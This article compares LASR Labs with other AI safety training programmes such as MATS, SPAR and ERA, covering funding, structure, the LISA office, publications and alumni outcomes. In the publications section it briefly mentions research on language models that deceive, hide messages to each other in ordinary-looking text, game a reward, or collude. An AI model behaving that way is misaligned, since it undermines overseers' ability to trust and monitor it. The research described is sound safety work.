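# LASR Labs and other AI safety training programmes: how they compare and where their alumni go

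## What is LASR Labs, and how is it tied to the London Initiative for Safe AI?

LASR Labs, short for London AI Safety Research Labs, is a research training programme in London run by the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Participants work full-time for 13 weeks in teams of three or four, and each team writes a technical paper on AI safety under an experienced researcher. The teams work from the office of a separate charity, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which also houses research organisations and other training programmes. The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research, a public-private partnership, is a different body with the same abbreviation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* dates that partnership to November 2024.

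AI safety research looks for ways to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) explains that technical work has typically aimed at systems that are reliable and secure and that follow instructions. Rough adds that people in the field still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. LASR Labs wants its projects to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.

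Universities teach machine learning, but few degrees lead straight into AI safety research. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, the founding team of LISA, described a field with no standard framework, in which almost every line of research was short of money and people. Graduates who want a research job in the field have to show judgement about which questions are worth pursuing, which is hard to learn without a supervisor, colleagues or money to live on. Short programmes provide all three for a few months. But Fox and colleagues saw the tightest bottleneck at the next step. Many people who had finished a relevant doctorate, or MATS (a fellowship that pairs researchers with mentors), still struggled to find a post because existing organisations had few to offer. LISA's founders had these people in mind, while LASR Labs mostly serves people at the earlier training stage.

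### From AI Safety Hub Labs to LASR Labs

AI Safety Hub first ran the programme, under a different name, with money from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). One early grant, of £37,359, was for matching student researchers with mentors, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs*.

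By the summer of 2023 the scheme had roughly its present form. AI Safety Hub (2023) reported that 22 participants worked in five teams, each with a supervisor and 12 weeks to produce a preprint (a paper made public before peer review). Participants could work part-time. They were unpaid because the organisers were short of funds. The organisers mainly wanted to get people started in research, and wrote that the quality of the papers had pleasantly surprised them.

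LASR Labs (2024) advertised the next summer's round under the new name. It now asked participants to work full-time and in person at LISA, and offered travel expenses and weekday meals but mentioned no stipend. That autumn, in the call for its Spring 2025 round, LASR Labs (2024) lengthened the programme to 13 weeks and offered each participant £11,000.

At least some of the money came from the same funder, Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of £230,010 to LASR Labs for its fellowship. That would cover about 21 stipends of £11,000 if none of it went to other expenses. According to Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London*, a larger grant of £1,256,600 went to Arcadia Impact for several projects, including LASR Labs. Open Philanthropy did not publish how that sum was divided among the projects, so the cost per participant can't be calculated from the grants.

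LASR Labs is a project of Arcadia Impact, and applicants send their questions to an Arcadia Impact address. Arcadia Impact began as London EA Hub. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. When the organisation announced its new name, around the start of 2024, its projects were support for student groups at four London universities, an outreach scheme for people curious about AI safety, and a shared office. LASR Labs became one of its projects later.

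### How the programme works

The next round, Winter 2027, runs from 11 January to 9 April. LASR Labs opened applications in August 2026, closed them on 20 September and planned to send offers in November, after a skills assessment and an interview. It has no formal entry requirements, but looks for people who have machine learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills, are willing to keep experimenting when the outcome is uncertain, and reason clearly in writing. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety.

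LASR Labs seems to have raised its entry requirements. For the Spring 2025 round, it asked only for "at least some machine learning experience". For the following round, it asked for machine learning engineering experience (LASR Labs, 2025), and it has kept that wording since. The programme originally aimed to help beginners, but it now takes a fair number of people who already have strong CVs.

Participants spend the first week, which the organisers call week 0, choosing a research question. They study and criticise a handful of candidate projects, then state their preferences, and the staff match them into teams. In 2024 there were about 12 projects to choose from, and LASR Labs reported that everyone in the previous cohort had got one of their top-rated choices. The rationale is that two projects done equally well can differ enormously in how much they matter, and that people usually need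 years to learn to tell which matter more. A week can't replace those years, but it makes participants argue about a project's value before they commit three months to it. Choosing projects this late also means that people apply without knowing what they will work on or who will supervise them. LASR Labs had not yet named the Winter 2027 supervisors when it opened applications.

Each team spends the remaining 12 weeks on its paper, which it must submit as a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. Because a preprint counts, a team can meet the programme's goal without passing peer review. LASR Labs manages the teams alongside the supervisors and provides talks, career coaching and workshops on writing and engineering. In 2026 it added guidance on automating parts of the research.

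Participants in the Winter 2027 round receive £15,000 for living expenses, or about £1,150 a week, plus food, office space and flights. LASR Labs offered £11,000 in early 2025 and again in the previous round, in the summer of 2026. In 2024 participants from abroad had to arrange their own visas, with letters of recommendation from the organisers, but LASR Labs now supports them through Government Authorised Exchange, a UK visa scheme for temporary placements.

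Supervisors come mostly from places where participants might hope to work. LASR Labs named nine from its recent cohorts:

- David Africa, Magda Dubois and Satvik Golechha work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.
- Callum McDougall and Bartosz Cywinski work at Google DeepMind, and Stefan Heimersheim has ties to both DeepMind and the research nonprofit FAR.AI.
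- Felix Hofstätter works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.
- Dmitrii Krasheninnikov divides his time between the University of Cambridge and Anthropic.
- Andrew Draganov works at Arcadia Impact itself.

Hofstätter took part in the 2023 cohort, on the team that studied deception in language models. The list also shows that the programme's connections have changed. As late as autumn 2024, LASR Labs said its past supervisors came from Apollo Research, a small organisation called Decode Research and UK universities, and did not mention DeepMind or AISI.

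Recent topics include mechanistic interpretability (studying a network's internals to work out how it computes its answers) and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested). Other teams have built "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it.

### What the teams have published

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, most prominently NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each has a main track, where reviewers reject most submissions, and workshops, which take shorter or less finished work and are easier to get into. LASR Labs sometimes fails to distinguish between the two in its advertising.

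The 2023 cohort wrote five papers, three of which were accepted at NeurIPS workshops by the end of that year. One formally defined collusion between learning agents and proposed three mechanisms that provably reduce it in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of repeated cooperation. Another examined a method for using a language model's internal activations to tell whether a sentence is true. The third found that reinforcement learning tends to make a language model rely on whichever features it could already extract easily, though the team tested no model larger than GPT-2 Large, which was small even then. The other two papers, on deception and on 17 ways of specifying a task for a learning agent, were still under review. Within months LASR Labs counted four acceptances out of five, at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, so the fourth was presumably a main-conference paper at ICLR.

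All five papers from 2024 went to NeurIPS workshops. Three dealt with the internals of language models. One of these, *A is for Absorption*, is about a failure of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into readable features. The other two papers dealt with behaviour, one with models that hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text and the other with honest models that learn to game a reward within a single conversation. LASR Labs claimed no main-conference paper for this cohort in its 2025 call.

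LASR Labs' main-track results date from 2025. It reports three papers at the main NeurIPS conference that year, including one selected for an oral presentation, and a best-paper award at an ICML workshop. It also reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the Spring 2025 cohort's papers, and Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, credits the oral presentation to that cohort. If all three NeurIPS papers were theirs, the cohort would have written six, but one or more could have come from an earlier group, because teams often revise a workshop paper and submit it to a main conference a year later. Neither of the 2026 calls gives an acceptance rate for the Summer 2025 or Winter 2026 cohorts.

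These are LASR's own counts, but anyone can check them against the conferences' published programmes, so the improvement since 2023 looks real. The numbers are small, however, and different reviewer decisions on a couple of papers would change the percentages a lot.

### LISA, the office

LISA opened in September 2023. According to its fundraising page, its co-founders were Mike Brozowski, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who all came from MATS. Kidd, who also co-founded MATS, was its co-director with Smith, and Brozowski had managed its business operations in London. LASR Labs therefore has its desks in an office that the leaders of MATS, a larger programme that recruits from much the same pool, helped to set up.

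LISA's legal name is Safe AI London Ltd. The company dates from June 2023 and became a registered charity on 14 January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry. The name can confuse readers of grant records, because Arcadia Impact's outreach scheme is also called Safe AI London. Kidd remains a trustee of LISA, as does Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

Open Philanthropy has also paid for much of this. Its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists three grants to LISA totalling about £2.5 million. The largest was £1,268,000 in March 2025, and the earlier two were £563,600 and £640,000, the latter over two years. LISA also charges long-term residents for their desks, at rates that depend on their circumstances. In its early fundraising, LISA estimated that staff and a basic office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per researcher. A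 fuller version, with subsidised desks and ten research fellowships, would have cost about $3.7 million.

LASR Labs is a project of Arcadia Impact, a separate charity from LISA, and works from LISA's office. When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it named the shared office as its main project and listed LASR Labs among the programmes working there, alongside several that plainly belong to other organisations. Arcadia Impact registered as a charity six weeks after LISA, and the Charity Commission's *ARCADIA IMPACT* entry lists no trustee in common with LISA's. Around the start of 2024, when a reader asked how the two were related, Arcadia Impact replied that they had no official connection and had never worked on a project together. LASR Labs now links them. They also share a funder, and some people have been involved with both. Callum McDougall, now a LASR supervisor, sat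 on LISA's first advisory board.

The mix of tenants changes from year to year. The lists below give examples, so an organisation missing from one may still have been a tenant.

| Date | Organisations | Training programmes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact, Leap Labs | ARENA, LASR Labs, MATS extension, PIBBSS | Fox and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact | ARENA, Catalyze Impact, LASR Labs, MATS extension, PIBBSS, Pivotal | LISA |
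| Early 2026 | Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact | ARENA, LASR Labs, Pivotal | LASR Labs |
| August 2026 | Apollo Research, IAPS, Tarbell | ARENA, LASR Labs, Pivotal | LASR Labs |

Apollo Research appears throughout, as does ARENA, a short course in machine learning engineering for safety work. The two most recent additions work outside technical research. IAPS is a policy think tank, and Tarbell supports journalists who cover AI.

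### What the office is for, and whether it works

Fox and colleagues argued for LISA on practical grounds. They said that people who research alone get less done, and that an ordinary rented office does not make up for the lack of colleagues in the same field. Their examples of what a shared office can offer included ten minutes with someone who will challenge your latest idea, help installing software, and a room where it is safe to discuss sensitive findings. Small organisations also struggle to attract speakers and find their first employees, which is easier when a hundred potential listeners and recruits work in one building. LASR teams can also meet working researchers from outside the programme at lunch.

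The most specific evidence comes from ARENA, which ran its fourth course at LISA in September and early October 2024. On the last day, it surveyed its 33 participants, who rated the value of being in the LISA environment 8.9 out of 10 on average. They most often named meeting talented and like-minded people as what they had gained most from the course. Between 80 and 100 people were using the office at the time, including LASR's summer cohort for the first few weeks. One ARENA participant described learning from a LASR team working on a very similar problem.

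That rating is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. The same people gave the whole course 9.1 for enjoyment, so a good month may have raised every score, and ARENA had no group in another building to compare them with. ARENA also had an interest in the result, because James Fox, who directed the course and edited the report, was LISA's research director in its early days. The respondents were willing to criticise, though, as several complained about their accommodation and the long journey to the office.

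LASR's own feedback supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. Participants in summer 2024 rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.25 out of 10, and two of the three testimonials in LASR Labs' next call praised the LISA offices. The ratings cover the programme as a whole, and the organisers picked the testimonials for an advertisement.

LISA has also listed five papers by authors who worked mainly from its office. They include an influential early paper on sparse autoencoders and *The Reversal Curse*, which showed that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". All five came out in September or October 2023, within weeks of the office opening, so most of the work must have been done before then. The list is some evidence of the first residents' calibre, but very little evidence of how the office helped them.

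Arcadia Impact's decision to base LASR Labs at LISA may be better evidence than any of this. Arcadia has had its own shared office since 2023, and users estimated in a survey that it gave them 6.3 extra productive hours a week. One Open Philanthropy grant supported both that office and LASR Labs, yet the LASR teams still went to LISA. Part of the reason may be practical, since Arcadia's office mostly serves people working on their own, while LISA takes in whole organisations and programmes. But because Arcadia had its own office available, it presumably also expected participants to benefit from the other people working at LISA.

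## How does LASR Labs differ from MATS, SPAR and ERA?

LASR Labs puts participants into teams and asks each team to write a paper. Other programmes usually build the work around a mentor or the participant's own project. MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, pairs each fellow with a working researcher, mainly in Berkeley and London. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, also pairs people with mentors, but online and part-time. ERA is a fellowship in Cambridge that covers AI policy as well as technical research.

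Three of the four programmes overlap this winter. LASR Labs runs from 11 January to 9 April 2027, MATS from 19 January to 10 April, and ERA from 18 January to 26 March. Their application deadlines all fell between 6 and 20 September, so one person could apply to all three but accept only one place. LASR Labs and MATS compete most directly, since their dates nearly coincide and both offer technical researchers office space in London. Like LASR Labs, MATS raised its pay for this round, from $5,000 a month in the autumn to $6,400.

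The figures below come from the programmes themselves. SPAR's terms are from its Spring 2026 round, and the cohort sizes are from the rounds shown in brackets.

| | LASR Labs | MATS | SPAR | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | London | Berkeley or London | Remote | Cambridge |
| Length | 13 weeks | 12 weeks | 3 months | 10 weeks |
| Hours a week | Full-time | 40 | 5–20 | Not stated |
| Stipend | £15,000 | $6,400 a month | None | £10,000 |
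| Compute budget | None advertised | Up to $16,000 a month (technical) or $8,000 (other) | Grants of up to $30,000 per project | None advertised |
| Cohort size | Not announced (22 in 2023) | 120 (summer 2026) | 309 (autumn 2025) | 24 (summer 2026) |
| Who picks the project | Participants rank several, staff match them | Mentor, or mentor and fellow together | Mentor | Fellow, with help from staff |
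| Individual or team | Teams of 3–4 | Mostly individual | Mentor decides, often a team | Individual |
| Expected output | Submitted paper | Research plan and symposium talk | Demo Day presentation, usually a paper | Completed research project |
| Funded extension | None advertised | 6–12 months | None advertised | 6 months or more for top fellows |

### Who chooses the project

At MATS, mentors have a large say in who gets in. Applicants first complete a general application and, for empirical work, one or two assessments, including a three-to-five-hour coding test. They then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors rank the applicants they want to work with, and MATS makes offers by matching those rankings with the applicants' own. Applicants therefore need to suit a particular mentor, but they know roughly what they will work on before accepting.

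After that, a fellow's freedom depends on the stream. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cybersecurity stream in which the mentors assign the direction and the fellow chooses the tactics. In a more philosophical stream, about when people can justifiably trust AI, the mentor and fellow try to agree on a topic by the second week. The process in the "megastream", a large group of mentors who share one application, is close to LASR's week 0. Anthropic holds a session where dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences.

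LASR Labs gives every participant a week to compare projects, which suits people who don't yet know what to study but is a poor fit for anyone who has already decided.

ERA gives its fellows more room to shape their projects than SPAR does. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, staff make the offers first, then help fellows develop their project ideas and find them mentors. At SPAR, the mentor writes the project proposal, sets the application questions and decides whom to accept, if anyone.

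### Size, hours and selection

SPAR can take far more people because it doesn't need to house them, fly them in or pay them. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees across 55 countries working on 80 projects in autumn 2025. SPAR listed 137 projects for the next round. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, its largest cohort up to then.

SPAR is smaller than its headcount suggests. Its 309 mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, which is as many hours as 39 to 155 people would work on a 40-hour week, so SPAR and MATS may be about the same size in total hours. SPAR's projects averaged almost four mentees each, about the same as a LASR team, but LASR's team members work full-time and in the same building.

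Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS, would bet that the average SPAR participant has significantly less research impact than the average MATS fellow. Kidd has an obvious interest in that answer, but he also said there might be many confounders and suggested a long-term study of several programmes. The difference in hours alone would produce a gap, since a SPAR mentee works 65 to 260 hours over 13 weeks and a MATS fellow works about 480.

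Selection would widen the gap between MATS and SPAR. SPAR does not require research experience, and it looks for mentors at about the level of a MATS fellow or a late-stage doctoral student. Kidd says MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who started an application for summer 2025. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives autumn 2025 acceptance rates ranging from 13% for people who applied to one or two projects to 33% for those who applied to between six and ten. Kidd is probably right about the averages, but an applicant can't infer from them which programme would be more helpful.

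ERA may be harder to get into than either. A rejected applicant to its Winter 2026 round had heard that there were more than 3,000 applications for 30 places, which would be an acceptance rate of about 1%.

### Pay and what comes after

MATS has the most generous package. Its stipend of about $19,200 over the 12 weeks is close to LASR's £15,000 at $1.30 to the pound, but MATS also covers housing, while LASR participants pay London rents out of their stipend. MATS's technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing power for experiments. LASR Labs doesn't advertise a figure for this, though its teams may still get some.

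The chance to extend a placement may matter more than the stipend. MATS offers a further 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month and accepts more than 80% of the fellows who apply. ERA employs its top fellows as research scholars for six months or more. LASR Labs advertises nothing similar, so participants who want to continue their project have to find a job, a grant or a supervisor with funding.

LASR Labs helps people from abroad get a UK visa, which is one reason to prefer it if they want to work in London. For its summer 2026 round, MATS supported US visas but not visas for its London office.

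### Governance

LASR Labs covers the narrowest range of subjects because it only takes technical projects, while MATS, SPAR and ERA also take policy projects. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists seven people in technical safety, nine in governance and eight in technical governance (tools for measuring AI systems and checking whether developers follow the rules). One fellow studied corporate criminal liability for dangerous AI development, and another studied how UK public services could report AI incidents. The cohort included lawyers and a former UN Development Programme official, who would struggle to meet LASR's request for machine learning engineering experience. MATS and SPAR both added biosecurity in 2026.

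### LASR's case for itself

LASR Labs tells applicants that MATS, ERA and similar programmes are excellent options. It recommends its own programme to people who want to write an academic-style paper, like working in a team and are open to learning about many kinds of project. It also mentions research taste (a sense of which questions are worth asking), skill in automating research, and the rigour that a full-time team of three or four makes possible.

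The argument about rigour is plausible, since four people working for 12 weeks can put 48 person-weeks into one paper, against 12 for a MATS fellow working alone. They can run experiments side by side, and one of them can try to reproduce another's result before it goes into the paper. But the team spends some of that time on coordination, and a MATS fellow who wins an extension gets 38 to 64 weeks in total, so the team's advantage in labour applies mainly to the first three months. AI tools may shrink it further, since a fellow with a large compute budget can use them for some of the work a teammate would have done. Nobody seems to have directly compared the quality of team and solo papers.

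LASR Labs focuses on papers but doesn't clearly produce more of them per person than MATS. MATS counts more than 215 publications and 631 alumni, or about one paper for every three people. LASR Labs, by design, produces one for every three or four. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because MATS's newest alumni have had little time to publish and LASR Labs accepts a preprint as a finished paper. Nearly everyone at LASR Labs should leave with their name on a paper, whereas some MATS fellows presumably leave with several and others with none.

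A LASR participant may be listed as a paper's third or fourth author. Machine learning readers usually give the first author most of the credit, and a team of four has only one first place unless its members agree to share it. MATS's megastream fellows often get funding to finish their projects, and usually end up as first or joint first author. A middle place on a good paper is still very valuable to someone who has never published, but much less so to someone who already has two or three papers.

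Participants also give up some choice of topic, since they choose among projects that LASR Labs has gathered and then agree on the details with two or three teammates and a supervisor. In return, they get a week of practice at judging projects, which most MATS streams don't seem to offer in the same form.

Anyone who wants to work at LISA without joining a team could consider Pivotal Research, which ran a nine-week fellowship there in summer 2026 for about 25 people, each with an external mentor. It paid £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants. It offers extensions of up to six months, and about 90% of the fellows who applied for one in the previous cohort got it.

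### Which programme suits whom

LASR Labs is aimed at engineers who want to write a first paper. They already have the skills it asks for, and don't need a research question or a contact in the field. Working in a team also gives them some protection, because a beginner working alone can spend a month on a bad idea before anyone notices. MATS is also worth applying to. If both programmes make an offer, MATS's extension and housing are strong reasons to choose it, provided that the mentor is a good match and the engineer is comfortable leading a project.

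LASR Labs is probably the wrong place for a doctoral student with a chosen research question, since the student would have to put the question aside for three months. ERA invites people who want to deepen or redirect an existing research agenda. MATS works well if one of its mentors is already interested in the question, and the stream descriptions give enough detail to check this before applying. The student could also join SPAR as a mentor. SPAR lets senior graduate students propose any project within its areas, and junior ones propose something close to their existing research. The student would keep the question, gain several assistants and be able to apply for up to $30,000 in research expenses, but would have to spend 2 to 10 hours a week supervising.

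SPAR suits people who can't leave a job. LASR Labs requires full-time attendance in London. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates work 20 hours a week, but that is still a lot on top of a job. SPAR has projects that need as little as five hours a week, and it ends with an online Demo Day where staff from AI safety organisations can see the results. Applications per project ranged from five to 249 in autumn 2025, so an applicant's chances depend heavily on which projects they choose. People who applied to more projects got in more often, although they may have been keener or better qualified.

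### Shared mentors, advisers and funders

The programmes compete for applicants but share many mentors. David Africa of AISI has supervised at LASR Labs and offered a SPAR project in spring 2026. Andrew Draganov, whom SPAR listed under LASR Labs, also offered a project that round. Two Arcadia Impact staff members offered two more, and other mentors came from MATS and ERA. Robert Kirk supervised at LASR Labs in Winter 2026, and an ERA fellow worked with him at AISI that summer.

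Kidd has the widest set of roles. Kidd runs MATS, is a trustee of LISA, has advised Pivotal since 2024, and gives out grants through Manifund, a funding platform.

Some of the programmes also share a funder. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* describes the grant as part of an effort to grow the community of people working on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also supports Pivotal indirectly, through its grants to LISA. These ties mostly help applicants, since someone who doesn't get into one programme may meet the same mentors in another. They are less helpful to anyone who wants an outside opinion, because the people who know these programmes best often work for one of them or depend on the same funder.

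## Where do participants go afterwards?

LASR Labs tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It names six organisations that have taken them, but doesn't name the people or say how many went to each. The only head counts date from spring 2024, when LASR Labs reported that three of the 22 people in its 2023 cohort were working at AISI and a fourth was on the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Several others were still working with their supervisors or doing AI safety research in a PhD. LASR Labs therefore named a specific employer for 18% of the cohort.

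### The named destinations

The list has changed with almost every call for applications. In autumn 2024 LASR Labs added Leap Labs, a small interpretability company, and def/acc, a startup incubator run by the investor Entrepreneur First. By the following spring it had replaced both with Apollo Research and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). LASR Labs was using the 90% figure by early 2026, when it advertised its summer round. In August 2026 it repeated the figure and added Geodesic Research and the "EU AI Act office", which presumably means the European Commission's AI Office, to the list.

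| Kind | Destination | When LASR Labs named it |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team | Every call since spring 2024 |
| Government | AISI | Every call since spring 2024 |
| Government | EU AI Act office | August 2026 |
| Research group | Apollo Research | Since spring 2025 |
| Research group | Geodesic Research | August 2026 |
| Startups | Leap Labs, def/acc | Autumn 2024 only |
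| Funder | Coefficient Giving | Since spring 2025 |
| University | PhD programmes | Every call since spring 2024 |
| Further research | Continued work with a LASR supervisor | Every call since spring 2024 |
| Further research | Independent research | Autumn 2024 only |

The OpenAI entry was originally based on one person and may still be. LASR Labs writes that alumni "have gone on to work" at the listed organisations, so an entry would stay accurate even if that person had since left. Felix Hofstätter, the 2023 participant who now works at Apollo Research, is one of the alumni the list is based on.

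Testing models is the most consistent theme. The OpenAI team, AISI and Apollo all do it, and those three and Coefficient Giving have been on the list longest. Coefficient Giving is an unusual destination. Someone who helps choose its grants could have more influence than most researchers, but it is also LASR's main known funder and now employs at least one LASR alum.

AISI and Apollo both supply supervisors and hire alumni. Working on a paper for three months with someone from AISI is much like a long job interview, and this is probably one of the most useful things the programme offers. A supervisor's employer doesn't always hire participants, though. Google DeepMind also supplies several supervisors, but LASR Labs has never listed it as a destination. LASR Labs would have an obvious reason to advertise jobs there, so probably few alumni, if any, have gone to DeepMind.

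### What the 90% leaves out

LASR Labs doesn't give the number of alumni or a date for the 90% figure, or explain how it collected the information. The 2023 cohort had 22 people, and the five teams of 2024 had about 20 in total. If the two 2025 cohorts were similar in size, a rough guess is that about 80 people had finished by early 2026, and 90% of them would be about 72. The named destinations could account for most of those 72 or for fewer than ten.

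It's also unclear what counts as work. Right after giving the 90% figure, LASR Labs adds that many alumni have continued with their supervisors or are doing safety research in their PhDs. If the 90% includes these people, some of them may be unpaid, and some may have been doctoral students before they applied. If it doesn't, nine in ten alumni have found jobs in a small and competitive field, which would be remarkable.

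The boundaries of the field are just as uncertain. The calls give the 90% figure for "AI safety/security", whereas Nawab, in a recruitment email from March 2026, gave it for AI safety alone. That may only be loose wording, since AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. But people do disagree about whether particular jobs count as safety work. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one person building safety startups at def/acc classed the job as capabilities work (work that makes AI more powerful), although LASR Labs had listed def/acc among its good outcomes.

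The 90% figure was the same in August 2026 as in March, although the Winter 2026 cohort must have finished in between. LASR Labs may not have updated it, or the new graduates may have found work unusually fast. The figure is believable as the share of alumni who have done some kind of AI safety work since leaving, including study, but it does not measure how many hold a paid safety job today.

### What MATS reports

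MATS counts only alumni who "are working" in the field, a stricter test than LASR's because it excludes people who have since left. MATS also excludes its newest graduates, who have had little time to find a job. In a fundraising appeal for its 2026 programmes, Kidd wrote that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety, out of 446 alumni in all. He also wrote that 10% had founded safety organisations or teams, and his examples included Apollo Research, where LASR alumni regularly go.

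MATS still used the 80% figure when it recruited for autumn 2026, but changed it to 75% of those who finished before 2026 for the next round. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left the field, since the group now includes everyone who graduated in 2025. If the 2025 graduates make up a third of the group and 80% of the older alumni still work in the field, about 65% of the 2025 graduates would be working in it. That would be unsurprising so soon after a fellowship. Some older alumni may also have left the field, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

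The figure for founders has stayed at 10%, but its definition has changed. Kidd's figure covered founders of organisations or teams, while the figure in the two later calls covers co-founders of "active AI safety startups". Alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives, according to the same calls. Ten per cent of 631 alumni would be about 63 people, which fits that number if initiatives typically have about two founders each.

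Comparing LASR Labs' 90% with MATS's 75% is unfair to MATS, because LASR Labs seems to count all alumni who have ever worked in the field, and MATS only those who work in it now.

### One MATS cohort, five months on

MATS has also published a much more detailed account of the 36 people who took its extension from April to July 2024. All had completed the ten-week main programme, and the extension gave them up to four more months of support. About 45% of them worked from LISA. Eighteen of the 36 answered a survey or gave an interview about five months later, and the data run to early December 2024.

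Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. The other three people (17%) had no job, which MATS defined broadly as any paid position in a company, a university or another programme. MATS called their situation a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme.

The breakdown by activity is more revealing than the 61%:

- Six people were doing independent research.
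- Four were doing PhDs.
- One worked at a technical safety organisation.
- One was building up skills in industry, outside AI safety.
- Three were unemployed.

MATS leaves the remaining three out of this breakdown. Elsewhere in the same report, it says about 17% were at established organisations, which would be three people instead of one. Even if three is correct, most of the people working on AI safety were not employees of a safety organisation. One person had co-founded a new one, Decode Research.

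Most of the group had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned this and succeeded, though one person did join such a company in a technical job outside safety. Two people who wanted to do a PhD went on to do one. Another person got the job they wanted at a safety organisation and thought they probably wouldn't have got it without MATS.

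MATS attributed this partly to a shortage of jobs and partly to people having no backup plan or lacking technical experience. In a separate survey at the end of the extension, most of the 16 respondents worried about experience requirements. They mentioned that top labs ask for three to five years of software or machine learning engineering. This may help explain why LASR Labs now looks for engineering experience when selecting participants.

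The sample is so small that one person's new job would move each percentage by almost six points. People who were doing badly may also have been less willing to reply, or more willing if they wanted help. The job market has also changed since 2024. Kairos, which runs SPAR, used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. But competition has grown. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

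### What ERA and SPAR publish

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of its more than 200 fellows by name, with their employers. Four are at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research institute, and three are at AISI. RAND, a US research organisation, and the Institute for Law & AI have two each. None of the 27 is at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

ERA takes many more policy researchers than LASR, but both programmes have alumni at AISI, Apollo Research, Coefficient Giving and def/acc. The last three each have one ERA alumnus. People from both programmes are competing for jobs at some of the same small organisations.

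ERA gives names, so readers can look people up, and at least one entry is out of date. ERA lists Claire Dennis as working at GovAI, but according to a profile on the same page, Dennis has since moved to Microsoft to work on AI governance. The 27 people are also a selection, making up at most 13.5% of ERA's fellows. ERA doesn't report what the others are doing, and many of them may well be in the field too.

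SPAR publishes less about individuals. In its call for spring 2026, SPAR said past participants had found part-time and full-time roles in AI safety, but gave no numbers. The best available figure covers all of Kairos's programmes, which include SPAR and support for university groups. Kairos found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part.

Kairos explains how it got this number, but LASR Labs doesn't explain how it got the 90%. Kairos had an AI agent search for what past participants were doing, and staff checked each case by hand. They counted only full-time jobs at organisations they considered focused on AI safety or policy. Kairos calls the result conservative, and it probably is, since an automated search will miss some people.

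Eighty is a small share of everyone who has taken part. SPAR alone had 309 mentees in autumn 2025, so even if all 80 had come from that round, they would be only 26% of it, and the true share must be well below that. But many SPAR mentees are students or have other jobs, and never planned to change career straight after a part-time project, so the programme could still be useful even if its rate is low.

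### A dataset of 647 LinkedIn profiles

The most useful outside evidence comes from Christopher Clay, who reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, which did not include LASR Labs or SPAR. His data probably date from late 2025 or early 2026, because one response to his results compared them with MATS's claim of 446 alumni, the number Kidd gave when raising money for 2026. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a later audit of the field, dates his work to January 2024, which is almost certainly too early.

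Clay preliminarily estimated that 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This matches MATS's own figure of 80%, which is encouraging, although MATS fellows made up a third of the sample. Clay made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and didn't formally define working in AI safety.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and thought these people were between a third and a half of all alumni. Those who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If only half of the people Clay missed were still in AI safety, the overall share would be 60% to 65%. Some senior people may also leave old fellowships off their profiles, which would have the opposite effect, but probably a smaller one.

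Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the sample, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of them may be making AI more powerful, which is the opposite of what many funders intended. The estimate doesn't show how many of the 30 do this work, or how many other alumni joined the same companies' safety teams.

The data on movement between programmes are more reliable, because they depend less on judging what counts as safety work. The table shows how many people did another fellowship before or after the one named.

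| Fellowship | Profiles | Another before | Another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
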